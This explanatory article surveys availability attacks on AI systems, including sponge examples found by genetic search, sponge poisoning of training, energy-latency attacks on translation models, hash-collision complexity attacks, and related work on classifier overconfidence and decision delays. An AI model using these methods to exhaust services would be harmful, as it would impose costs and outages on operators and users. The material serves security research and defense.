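# Can crafted or ambiguous inputs trap an AI system in endless computation?

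## What would it mean for an input to trap an AI system?

An availability attack aims to delay, exhaust or stop a computer system, rather than make it answer wrongly or leak data. Against an AI system, the attacker often uses a crafted input, such as an image, sentence or document of ordinary size that takes far more computation to process than similar inputs. Whether such an input can trap the system depends on how the system works. A plain classifier, which assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, does essentially the same amount of work on every input, whether clear or confusing. Object detectors, text generators and agents (language models that run in a loop of choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results) do a varying amount of work, and an attacker can increase that amount, in some experiments more than a hundredfold. Even then, the computation seldom runs forever.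 It usually ends when it reaches a cap, a fixed limit on tokens, steps, candidates, time or money that the operator enforces from outside the model.

### Fixed and input-dependent cost

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The input enters as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results on. One complete run from the first layer to the last is called a forward pass. In a plain image classifier, the designers fix the size of every layer in advance. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs performs a million multiplications whether the picture shows a dog, a dog in fog, or television static. The last layer produces one score per label, and the software reports the label with the highest score. This takes no longer when the top scores are close, and the procedure has no step that reruns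 the network when the result is uncertain.

Text-generating models, by contrast, run one forward pass for each new token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software appends the token to the text so far and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end-of-sequence token, the symbol that ends the output, or the output reaches a cap. A reply of 20,000 tokens therefore takes about 20,000 passes. The number of passes isn't set in advance. It depends on the tokens the model generates, which depend on the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt has some control over how much computation the model does.

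Some systems fall between these two cases because their designers deliberately let the amount of computation vary, to save money. In an early-exit network, an easy input leaves from one of the first layers and only a hard one goes through them all. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes the tradeoff in such designs, which bring average computation below the maximum but may let an attacker undo the saving by steering inputs onto the longest path. Suppose a network uses 10 units of computation at full depth and ordinary inputs use 4 on average. An operator who has bought hardware for an average of 4 will not have enough capacity if every input uses 10. The architecture limits the attacker to this 2.5-fold increase. A text generator's layers don't impose a comparably low limit, because they run again for every token.

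### Three senses of "unbounded"

Writers on this subject use "unbounded" to describe at least three different situations, and readers need to know which one applies before they can judge a reported attack.

In the strict sense, an unbounded computation never ends. The standard example is a program that counts upwards and has no instruction to stop. Only something outside the program can halt it, such as full memory, a power cut or an operator.

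A second kind of computation runs until a cap stops it. Suppose an operator limits a text generator to 8,000 tokens per reply, and on some prompt the model does not produce the end-of-sequence token before reaching that limit. The reply is cut off at 8,000 tokens, and an observer cannot tell whether the model would have finished at token 8,001, at token 50,000 or never. The measured length therefore depends on the operator's limit as well as the prompt, and a report that an attack "reached the limit" gives only a lower bound on how long the reply would have been without one.

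In the third situation, the system does many times more computation than usual but finishes on its own. This is a weaker claim, but the harm is not always smaller. If a service's users give up after thirty seconds, a ten-minute computation is a failure even if it is certain to finish.

The loosest and most official usage comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) applies the term "unbounded consumption" to any language-model application that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled queries. The scenarios it lists, none of which requires endless computation, include oversized inputs, floods of requests, ruinous bills under pay-per-use pricing, and the use of a model's answers to copy it.

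Gu and colleagues reserve "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or exhaustively mapped, and most of the studies in their survey have no such proof. The researchers reported the most computationally demanding inputs their searches found, so more demanding ones may exist.

### Availability, and the difference between a flood and a costly request

Security engineers traditionally sort attacks by what they damage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does the same for attacks on AI. An integrity violation makes a system perform badly at its purpose and produce the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy compromise, the taxonomy's broader term for what security engineers usually call a breach of confidentiality, leaks restricted information about the model or its training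 data. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service. For example, a car's camera system fails in integrity if it labels a stop sign as a speed limit, in confidentiality if an outsider can reconstruct photographs from its training set, and in availability if it labels the sign correctly but a second too late to brake.

Vassilev and colleagues classify "energy-latency attacks", which increase the energy or time a model needs, as attacks on availability, and they note that an attacker needs only the ability to send queries. When researchers announced the sponge example, an input crafted to maximise a neural network's energy use or delay, they wrote on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper that previous attacks on machine learning had targeted integrity or confidentiality.

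Operators commonly monitor a system's accuracy, but that alone may not reveal an attack that increases computation. Gu and colleagues point out that such an attack can leave the prediction unchanged, often by design.

The older and more familiar way to attack availability is to flood a service with requests until it has no capacity left for anyone else. The harm comes from the volume of requests, each of which may need little computation. Operators respond by limiting how many requests each sender may make, filtering out malformed or oversized ones, and buying spare capacity. A crafted input avoids many of these defenses because it arrives as a single well-formed request of normal size, and the excess work begins only inside the model. OWASP accordingly lists repeated requests and resource-intensive queries as separate scenarios. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of the whole list in August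 2026. Unbounded consumption, previously tenth, is sixth in the new edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise to a change of emphasis from denial of service to asymmetry of cost, and quotes the new text as warning of "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost" to the attacker.

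Honest users can also send requests that take a lot of computation, either because the question is hard or because they phrased it ambiguously. The operator pays for that computation too, and a limit that stops an attacker may also cut off an honest user.

### The algorithmic complexity attack

The idea that a small input can trigger a large amount of computation is older than its application to neural networks. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker could stall ordinary programs by choosing data that their algorithms process slowly. Their main target was the hash table, one of the most common data structures in computing.

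A hash table stores items under keys, such as names or web addresses, so that a program can find them quickly. A formula called the hash function turns each key into a number that determines which of many "buckets" the item goes in. Before adding an item, the program typically compares its key with every key already in that bucket, to avoid storing the same key twice. If the keys are well spread across the buckets, each bucket holds only a few, so adding an item takes a small and roughly constant number of steps.

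Now suppose an attacker supplies keys that all lead to the same bucket. The first key needs no comparison, the second needs one, the third needs two, and the nth needs n − 1. The total is n(n − 1)/2, or about n²/2. For 10,000 keys, that is about 50 million comparisons, whereas well-spread keys would have needed on the order of 10,000 steps. Doubling the input to 20,000 keys quadruples the total to about 200 million comparisons.

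Random keys will practically never all fall into the same bucket, whichever bucket that is. Crosby and Wallach put the probability at (1/b) to the power n − 1 for n keys and b buckets, so ten keys and 1,000 buckets give odds of one in 10²⁷. Ordinary testing is therefore very unlikely to reveal the danger, and the program can run well for years until somebody deliberately looks for bad inputs. For an attack to work, the hash function must be predictable and known to the attacker, the attacker must control or foresee what goes into it, and the program must accept enough hostile data for the squared term to matter.

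Crosby and Wallach met those conditions in real software. They prepared about 90,000 short strings that collide in one version of the programming language Perl, and another such set for a second version. Each version stored the strings meant for the other in less than 2 seconds, but took nearly two hours to store its own (6,506 seconds for the first version and 6,838 for the second). The comparison is fair because both sets consist of short strings built by the same method and differ only in their collisions.

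Their test on Bro, a program that watches network traffic for signs of intrusion, allows a direct comparison with flooding. On their machine Bro could handle about 1,200 connection-opening packets a second, which is only 400 kilobits of traffic, so a plain flood above that rate would have swamped it. Crafted packets had the same effect at 16 kilobits a second, a twenty-fifth of the bandwidth and less than a dial-up modem carried. Within seven minutes Bro had saturated its processor and begun to drop traffic, and in the most effective run at that rate it lost 71 percent of the packets. The attack still took tens of thousands of packets, because the extra work built up as they accumulated in the table. A flaw in one component does not always cripple the whole program. The same technique did much less to Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, which needed 14.57 minutes for the crafted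 addresses and 10.55 minutes for random ones.

All of these computations end. The hash table is an example of the third sense of "unbounded", and its worst case can be derived on paper. A program can prevent the attack by picking a secret random key for its hash function when it starts, so that the attacker can't predict which inputs collide. Crosby and Wallach found that well-made functions of this type reduce speed only slightly. Some of the programs they examined already used caps instead. One domain-name server stopped searching a bucket after 100 entries, and the Apache web server accepted at most 100 header fields per request.

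Flaws in this wider class still occur. A search pattern with the same kind of weakness brought down much of the network company Cloudflare in 2019, and GCVE's public database entry *CWE-400 Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* lists more than 5,400 vulnerabilities in which software fails to control its use of some resource, whether through this weakness or another. One, published in March 2026, is in the web framework Django, which on Windows takes disproportionately long to process certain characters in a web address.

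Gu and colleagues regard attacks that make neural networks use more computation as a specialised form of the algorithmic complexity attack. The two are related, but fixes for other algorithmic complexity attacks don't carry over easily to neural networks. A programmer can replace a hash function without any user noticing, whereas the length of a generated answer is part of what the user wants.

### The amplification factor

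To compare attacks one needs a measure of how much extra work they cause. The usual one is the amplification factor, the cost of an attack input divided by the cost of a comparable ordinary input. Gu and colleagues make "comparable" precise by taking a whole set of ordinary inputs and using the median:

amplification factor = M(attack input) ÷ median of M over the matched ordinary inputs

M is what the researcher measures, such as seconds, joules or tokens. If the attacker made the input by altering an ordinary one, the original's measurement replaces the median.

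The result depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a 50-word prompt causes a text generator to write 8,000 tokens. Compared with everyday questions of the same length, which have a median reply of 200 tokens, the factor is 40. Compared with 50-word requests for an essay, which have a median reply of 2,000 tokens, it is 4, although the attack and the operator's bill are the same. Gu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to match the two sides on model, settings, hardware and type of task, and to fix the comparison set in advance, without selecting it by the attacked quantity (here, reply length). The numerator can also depend on the operator's output cap. If the reply stopped at 8,000 tokens because of a cap, a cap of 32,000 might have given a factor anywhere from 40 to 160.

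The choice of what to measure matters just as much, as the attack on Bro shows. About 64,000 random packets took 0.86 minutes of processor time, and the same number of crafted packets took 44.50 minutes, a factor of about 52. Within the hash-table code alone, the time rose from 0.02 to 43.78 minutes, a factor of nearly 2,200. Both factors come from the same attack on the same machine. The larger one shows how badly the component failed, while the smaller one is closer to what the operator experienced. The larger factor is also less precise because 0.02 is rounded, and a true value between 0.015 and 0.025 would put the factor between roughly 1,750 and 2,900. Gu and colleagues warn about such small denominators, and where the baseline is zero they recommend reporting the absolute increase, since no ratio exists.

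A high factor can also be harmless. One hundred colliding keys need 4,950 comparisons, while well-spread keys need about 100 steps, so the factor is near 50, about the same as for Bro as a whole. A modern processor completes those comparisons in a small fraction of a second, so Apache's limit of 100 fields was enough even though the slow algorithm remained.

The factor also leaves out the attacker's own resources. Gu and colleagues find that most papers report only the victim's side, and they propose separating the resources needed once to devise an attack from those needed for each delivery. In the Perl experiment, preparation took about one hour of computing and the victim's work took almost two, a modest return for a single delivery. But the attacker needs to prepare only once, because the same strings would work against any program that stored them in the same version of Perl, and each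 delivery would take another two hours of its victim's computing.

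## What does an ordinary classifier do with an ambiguous or meaningless input?

An ordinary image classifier does the same arithmetic on every picture, so an ambiguous or meaningless picture doesn't slow it down. The risk is that the classifier gives an arbitrary or wrong label, sometimes with very high confidence. Its energy use is also nearly constant, except on specialised hardware that skips multiplications by zero, because some pictures produce more zeros than others.

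### From pixels to a label

Take ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier. Software first crops or scales each picture to a fixed size, usually 224 by 224 pixels, so a huge photograph and a thumbnail enter the network as equally long lists of numbers. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, put one forward pass at about 2 billion operations. The label scores at the end of the pass can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into positive values that add up to 1:

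value for a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

Researchers call the highest of these values the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a classifier has three labels, cat, dog and fox. A sharp photograph of a cat produces the scores 6.6, 2.0 and 2.0, which softmax turns into 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. A blurred photograph produces 2.03, 2.00 and 2.00, which become 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. For both pictures, the software computes three exponentials, adds them, divides three times, makes two comparisons to find the largest value, and reports "cat". An exact tie takes no more steps, because the software typically returns the first tied label in its list.

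The blurred picture's label is close to arbitrary, and slightly different lighting might have made it "dog". Softmax also has no output for "none of these labels". Its values have to add up to 1 across the available labels, so the classifier still labels a picture of a teapot as a cat, a dog or a fox.

### Meaningless images and high confidence

A classifier can label a meaningless image with high confidence, rather than producing nearly even values as it did for the blurred photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They started from random images, made random changes, and kept the versions that raised the network's confidence in some label. In fewer than 50 rounds, they produced static-like images that a network for reading handwritten digits classified as digits with 99.99 percent confidence.

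A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only 21.59 percent, although images for 45 classes reached 99 percent. Regular patterns worked better, with a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 rounds. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an image needs only the features that distinguish one class from the others to fool the network. The image classified as a starfish, for example, has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water but doesn't show a starfish. When they retrained the digit network to put such images in a separate class, the same search found new ones that fooled it.

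Adversarial examples, a related case, are ordinary pictures that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a classifier labels them differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network labelled an altered photograph of a lion as a library. The wrong labels often come with high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network's average confidence was 0.949 on ordinary test photographs and 1.000, to three decimals, on adversarial versions of them.

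Hein and colleagues also proved that high confidence on strange inputs follows from the way most image classifiers work. Between their layers, these networks apply an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. If all the numbers in an input are multiplied by a factor α and α keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From there on, the gap between the highest score and the next grows in proportion to α.

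Softmax confidence rises as the gap between the labels' scores grows. With two labels and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The proof covers almost every direction in which an input can move away from the training data, under the mild condition that no two labels' scores grow at the same rate.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their networks were confident, then clipped it back to the valid range. Between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95 percent. Even without scaling, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 82.5 percent on noise and 80 percent on photographs of house numbers. An even split over its ten classes would be 10 percent.

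Training can reduce this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained a network to assign equal confidence to every class on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Its average confidence on noise fell to 0.100 with no loss of accuracy. But on photographs from a related collection with different classes, its average confidence was 0.764, the same as without this training. A change of architecture gives a firmer guarantee for extreme inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a particular design stops confidence in the original classes from growing without limit.

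### Pictures on which people disagree

Some pictures are ambiguous to people too. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 people to label the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. The images are only 32 pixels square, so people can reasonably disagree about what some of them show. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how often people chose each label for each image.

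*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) assigns more than 80 percent of the images a label-uncertainty score below 0.1, so the official label usually matches what people see. It also reports that as classifiers become more accurate, a larger share of their remaining errors are on images people disagree about.

Ordinary training gives a network one "correct" label per picture, and Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained this way don't reproduce the spread of human answers. Training on the full spread made them much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, and raised accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent. A network can therefore learn to produce probabilities like 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for an ambiguous picture, without extra computation per picture.

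### Abstention and two sources of doubt

An operator can use such values to let a classifier abstain. The software compares the highest value with a threshold, say 0.7, and if the value is lower, it returns "don't know" or refers the picture to a person. This adds a single comparison. If the software sends doubtful pictures to a larger model instead, the amount of computation depends on the input. The blurred cat, at 0.34, would fall below the threshold. The static that scores 99.99 percent as a digit would pass, and Hein and colleagues note that an option to reject doesn't help with the inputs in their proof.

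Low confidence can have two causes, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, such as a photograph too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited training, and more data would reduce it. To separate them, researchers often train several networks on the same task and measure uncertainty as entropy, which for two labels runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split):

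entropy of the averaged values = average entropy of each network + disagreement between the networks

If every network gives the blurred animal 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, so the doubt is aleatoric. If instead half the networks give an unfamiliar breed 0.99 for cat and the other half give it 0.99 for dog, the averages are again 0.5 and 0.5, but each network has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits are disagreement. A sharper photograph would help in the first case, and more examples of the breed would help in the second. Five networks need five times as much computation as one for every picture, so an attacker can't increase the computation by sending a confusing one.

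Neither quantity measures whether the picture belongs to any of the labels. An input unlike those the model was trained on is called out-of-distribution, and researchers have long tried to detect such inputs by the model's low confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this approach confuses doubt about which label is right with doubt about whether any label is right. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Training on more photographs of cats and dogs would not help, because with enough of them all the networks in a group would agree on a label for the aeroplane too.

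ImageNet contains many familiar but ambiguous photographs, in which several labelled objects appear together. Li and colleagues tried to use the network's uncertainty to tell these from photographs of foreign classes, but scored only about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested 14 models with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, and on average the models accepted more than 60 percent of the foreign images too. An operator who abstains on low confidence would therefore reject many legitimate but ambiguous photographs while accepting most of the foreign ones.

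Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues estimate that any detection method applied to the features of the largest model they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, would still have an error above 5 percent. When they added an "anything else" class, it worked only for foreign images that resembled its training examples. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that methods that do well on varied collections such as ImageNet do worse in specialised uses where all the training images are of one kind, such as medical imaging, remote sensing and industrial inspection.

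### Hardware that skips zeros

The number of operations in a forward pass is fixed, but some chips skip multiplications by zero because they don't affect the result. ReLU turns many of the values inside a network, its activations, into zeros, which is called activation sparsity. Cinà and colleagues cite a finding that on average 44 percent of operations involve a zero, and an early chip design that halved energy use by skipping them. A picture that produces fewer zeros makes such a chip do more work. Ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) are mostly unaffected because, as Gu and colleagues point out, their standard software generally doesn't skip scattered zeros.

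In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They used two methods to search for inputs that take a lot of time or energy to process. The first, a genetic algorithm, starts with random inputs, measures the time or energy each one takes, keeps the 10 percent that take the most, and combines and alters those to make the next generation. It doesn't need access to the model's internals. The second, L-BFGS, is a standard optimisation method that uses the model's internal values to find changes to an image that would increase the model's activations. The researchers applied it only to images, because text changes in whole symbols and can't be adjusted gradually.

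On seven image classifiers, the inputs found by the searches took only 1 to 3 percent more energy to process than natural photographs. These differences were too small to measure reliably on a GPU, so the figures come from a simulated chip that skips calculations involving zeros. Random noise, which is meaningless as an image, took less energy than photographs, about 4 percent less on ResNet-18.

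The chip's design also limits how much any image could increase energy use. For ResNet-18, zero-skipping reduced the energy for a natural photograph to 0.871 of what the same chip would need without it. An image that cancelled the whole saving would increase energy use by about 15 percent. For DenseNet-161, the classifier with the most zeros, the limit is about 41 percent. The study's most effective images for ResNet-18 reached 0.899, which cancels about a fifth of the saving, although the announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper claimed that the attack could push vision accelerators to their worst case.

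Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, later found that the images that take more computation to process are nearly uniform in colour. The network's filters respond to patterns such as edges, so a flat image produces responses close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales the responses and shifts them, more often up than down. A small upward shift makes most of these tightly clustered responses positive, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. When responses are widely spread, some stay negative after the shift, and ReLU sets those to zero.

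In ResNet-18, the share of non-zero activations after ReLU was 0.495 for random noise, 0.592 for natural photographs, 0.672 for images found with L-BFGS and 0.710 for nearly uniform images. The older searches took between 23 and 136 minutes per image, while a uniform image takes almost no time to make. Photographs of open sky or underwater scenes have some of the same effect without any attacker. Müller and Quiring did not measure energy, but in Shumailov and colleagues' simulation, a rise in this share from 0.596 to 0.685 accompanied an increase of about 3 percent in energy use, so the uniform images would probably add only a few percent.

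An attacker who can interfere with training doesn't need special images. Cinà and colleagues introduced sponge poisoning, in which an attacker who controls a few of the training updates makes the model produce fewer zeros for every image while keeping its accuracy high. They report that this can remove almost all the benefit of zero-skipping hardware. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) extends the attack to mobile processors.

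### The same search on language models

Shumailov and colleagues got far larger effects with text. One reason is that unfamiliar strings break into more tokens than common words of the same length. In their example, a single typo increases a 16-letter word from 4 tokens to 7. Their search also found inputs that made translation models write long outputs. On a GPU, energy use rose about 31-fold for one English-to-German model and 26-fold for an English-to-Russian one, but only 4-fold for English to French.

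Text classifiers were also affected. On the longest inputs in the study, the language model RoBERTa used about twice its usual energy to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and nearly 27 times its usual energy to work out what a pronoun referred to. Random strings alone raised energy use on the pronoun task by a factor of 13.5. Attacks were less effective when the attacker couldn't query the target. Inputs found using one translation model raised the time or energy used by others by factors of roughly 1.6 to 3.3.

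The researchers then tried the genetic algorithm on Microsoft's Azure translation service, using inputs of only 50 characters and no knowledge of the service's internals. The slowest requests took about 6 seconds, against an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The reported factor of 6,000 is the ratio of a maximum to an average, and if 1 millisecond is a rounded figure, the true factor could be between 4,000 and 12,000. In their main tests, on their own hardware, the largest slowdown was only a factor of about 43. Without access to Azure's system, they couldn't establish how much of the delay came from the model itself.

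## Must a close decision take longer?

A close decision doesn't have to take longer if the system's designers accept an arbitrary answer when the alternatives are nearly equal. A digital classifier works this way. But for a physical device that responds smoothly to its surroundings, any deadline is too short for some inputs. Statistical tests that collect evidence until they reach a chosen level of confidence also take longer on close cases, and the extra time grows with the level chosen.

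### Buridan's Principle

An old problem, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, concerns an ass standing exactly halfway between two bales of hay. It has no reason to prefer either bale, so it starves. Lamport (2012), in *Buridan's Principle*, a paper he first wrote in 1984, turned the story into a claim about physical devices. If the input varies continuously and the possible outcomes are separate, no device can choose between them within a fixed time for every input. The argument puts the bales at positions 0 and 1 on a line and has four steps:

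1. An ass that starts at 0 is already at a bale and stays there, so it is still at 0 after t seconds. One that starts at 1 is still at 1.
2. The ass's position after t seconds depends continuously on where it started. A tiny change in the start can't produce a sudden jump in the later position.
3. A continuous quantity that is 0 at one end and 1 at the other takes every value in between. Some starting point therefore leaves the ass at 0.5 after t seconds, and a whole range of starting points around it leaves the ass short of both bales.
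4. The argument works for any t, whether a minute or a month.

The range of starting points that leave the ass undecided can still shrink very quickly. Suppose the ass walks away from the midpoint at a speed proportional to its distance from that point, so the distance grows by a factor of e (about 2.718) every second. The starting points that leave it undecided after t seconds then make up a fraction e^(−t) of the line, which is one part in 22,000 after 10 seconds and one in 485 million after 20. Only an ass at the exact midpoint never moves. Lamport likewise attributes the absence of starved asses to the negligible chance of placing one close enough to the balance point.

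Lamport's driving examples show that a close decision can cause a collision when there is a deadline and a long delay when there isn't. A driver waiting at an unguarded railway crossing has to go or stay before the train comes. Drivers who arrive early enough cross and those who arrive late wait, so by continuity some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can brake first and choose a side afterwards. He avoids hitting the tree, but he may sit in front of it for an arbitrarily long time.

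The common suggestion of adding a rule for hard cases, such as "stop if you can't decide", doesn't solve the problem, because the driver must then decide whether he can decide, and that question has borderline cases too. In his notes on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport mentions a newspaper proposal to settle very close elections by coin toss and leaves readers to find the flaw. If the toss applied to margins below 100 votes, the parties would go to court over whether the margin was 99 or 100.

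Random noise doesn't rule out long delays either. It can stop anyone from choosing an input that is sure to cause one, but they can still happen by accident. Similarly, vibrations will knock a carefully balanced ball off a knife edge, but they are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball from falling as to make it fall.

*On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017, written decades earlier) gives a more general proof. Its example is a device that reports which of two electrical pulses arrived first by emitting a positive pulse for one wire and a negative pulse for the other. The arrival times can shift gradually from one order to the other, so the output must change gradually too. But a positive pulse can't turn gradually into a negative one if the device has to emit a full pulse before a fixed deadline. Instead, the positive pulse has to come later and later until it never comes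 at all, after which a negative pulse can appear, very late at first and then sooner. The device's final state jumps from one outcome to the other, but the time to reach it grows without limit on both sides of the jump.

All this assumes continuity. Standard theorems prove continuity, under fairly natural conditions, for devices described by ordinary differential equations, but Lamport and Palais knew of no general theorem for partial differential equations. No experiment can confirm an unbounded delay, because a device that is still undecided after a week might decide within a year. Lamport's practical conclusion is therefore only that a decision may, on rare occasions, take far longer than expected.

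### Metastable circuits

Computer engineers ran into this problem in arbiters, circuits that make a discrete decision from a continuous input. Before each instruction, for example, a processor checks whether an external device has set a flag to request attention. If the flag is changing at that moment, a wire that should carry 0 volts for "no" or 5 volts for "yes" may carry 2.5, and some circuits may read this as "no" while others read it as "yes". Engineers call the undecided state metastability. In *Metastability and Synchronizers*, Ginosar (2011) describes a spacecraft whose power supply blew up in prelaunch tests because such a disagreement had switched on too many units at once.

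Ginosar models an undecided circuit as two halves whose voltages start almost equal and move apart exponentially. The time it takes to decide is

time = τ × ln(V₁ ÷ V₀)

where V₀ is the initial difference in voltage, V₁ is the difference at which the circuit has decided, and τ is a time constant that depends on the circuit. Starting ten times closer to balance adds only 2.3τ to the delay, while perfect balance would mean waiting forever. Since nobody knows V₀ in advance, engineers work with probabilities. The chance that a metastable circuit is still undecided after a time t is e^(−t/τ), which falls quickly but never reaches zero.

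In one of Ginosar's examples, a circuit running at a billion clock cycles per second enters metastability 2 million times a second. Its τ is 10 picoseconds and it has a full cycle of 1,000 picoseconds to settle, so the average time between failures is about 4 × 10²⁹ years. Low voltage and high temperature can raise τ to 100 picoseconds. Ginosar's formula then gives a failure about every two minutes, even if the input changes far less often. Waiting three cycles instead of one extends the average time between failures to more than 1,000 years.

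Adding a circuit to catch the remaining cases would not help. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) cites a proof by Marino that no digital circuit can reliably detect metastability, or resolve it while passing stable inputs through faithfully.

A deliberate search can also make the delay much longer. According to Lamport, a test circuit designed to find the points of indecision can make an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds. Well-chosen timing alone can therefore make a decision take at least a thousand times longer.

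### Why a digital classifier escapes

Lamport suggests that perception involves this kind of decision, since recognising a pattern of light as a chair, a table or a dog means making a discrete choice from a continuous input. A classifier makes the same choice without the delay because its input is already discrete. In a computer's memory, the voltage for each bit lies in one of two separate ranges, and the processor reads it only after it has settled. Buridan's problem still arises when the camera converts light into numbers, before the classifier runs.

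The classifier's scores also have finite precision, and a fixed rule breaks any exact tie. Changing one pixel by one level of brightness may change which score is higher, and the label then switches from "cat" to "dog" with no undecided state in between.

The drawback is that answers near the boundary are arbitrary, and even the rounding of a sum may decide the label. Reporting the confidence values, such as 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, avoids this because they can change gradually with the picture. Lamport makes the same point about a person who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and takes half of each. But a car's software can't settle whether to stop for a possible pedestrian by braking halfway, so at some point it usually has to turn the values into a decision.

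Digital systems are not guaranteed to decide quickly. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) cites a proof that arbitrarily long metastable states can also occur in purely digital systems. A plain classifier finishes on time because it runs a fixed number of steps, but a digital program that repeats a step until its confidence is high enough has no such guarantee.

### Wald's sequential test

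The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic procedure of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test. His *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) addressed how to choose between two hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. The test takes one observation at a time and stops when the evidence for either hypothesis is strong enough.

Suppose the observations follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 1. After each one, the test works out how much more probable the data so far would be if the mean were 1 than if it were 0. On a logarithmic scale, an observation x simply adds x − 0.5 to a running total that starts at zero. The test chooses "mean 1" when the total reaches an upper limit L and "mean 0" when it reaches −L. For an error rate of α in each direction,

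L = ln((1 − α) ÷ α)

At a 5 percent error rate, L is 2.94. Observations of 1.4, 0.3, 2.1 and 1.3 add 0.9, −0.2, 1.6 and 0.8, so the total reaches 3.1 and the test stops after four samples with the answer "mean 1".

Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, derives the average number of samples by ignoring overshoot, the amount by which the last observation carries the total past the limit. In a clear case, where the true mean really is 0 or 1, the total drifts towards the correct limit by 0.5 per sample. It ends there with probability 1 − α and at the wrong limit with probability α, so on average it has to travel (1 − 2α)L. Dividing by 0.5 gives

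average samples in a clear case = 2(1 − 2α)L

If the true mean is 0.5, exactly between the two hypotheses, the total has no drift and only wanders. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* gives a second identity of Wald's for this situation: the variance of one step, multiplied by the average number of steps, equals the average squared total at the end. The variance here is 1 and the squared total is L² at either limit, so

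average samples exactly between = L²

For comparison, the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* article "Sequential analysis" gives a formula for the best test with a number of samples fixed in advance. The table applies all three formulas to the example.

| Error rate | L | Clear case | Exactly between | Fixed-length test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.94 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 percent | 6.91 | 13.8 | 47.7 | 38.2 |
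| 1 in a million | 13.82 | 27.6 | 190.9 | 90.4 |

The ambiguous case needs 1.6 times as many samples as the clear one at an error rate of 5 percent, 3.5 times as many at 0.1 percent and 6.9 times as many at one in a million. The ratio grows as the error rate falls because the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to L in the clear case and to L² in the ambiguous one. In the ambiguous case, Wald's test needs fewer samples than a fixed-length test at 5 percent but more at 0.1 percent.

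When the true mean is 0 or 1, no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer samples on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Coad proves this for the case without overshoot. The result doesn't extend to means in between. In *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test to Reduce the Sample Size* (1960), Anderson pointed out that the test takes many observations for those means, where one cares little which answer it gives. He replaced the constant limits with limits that change as observations accumulate, and capped the number of observations. In the two cases he computed, this considerably reduced the average number of observations for means between the two hypotheses. By the optimality result, such a change can't also save samples on average when the mean is 0 or 1 at the same error rates.

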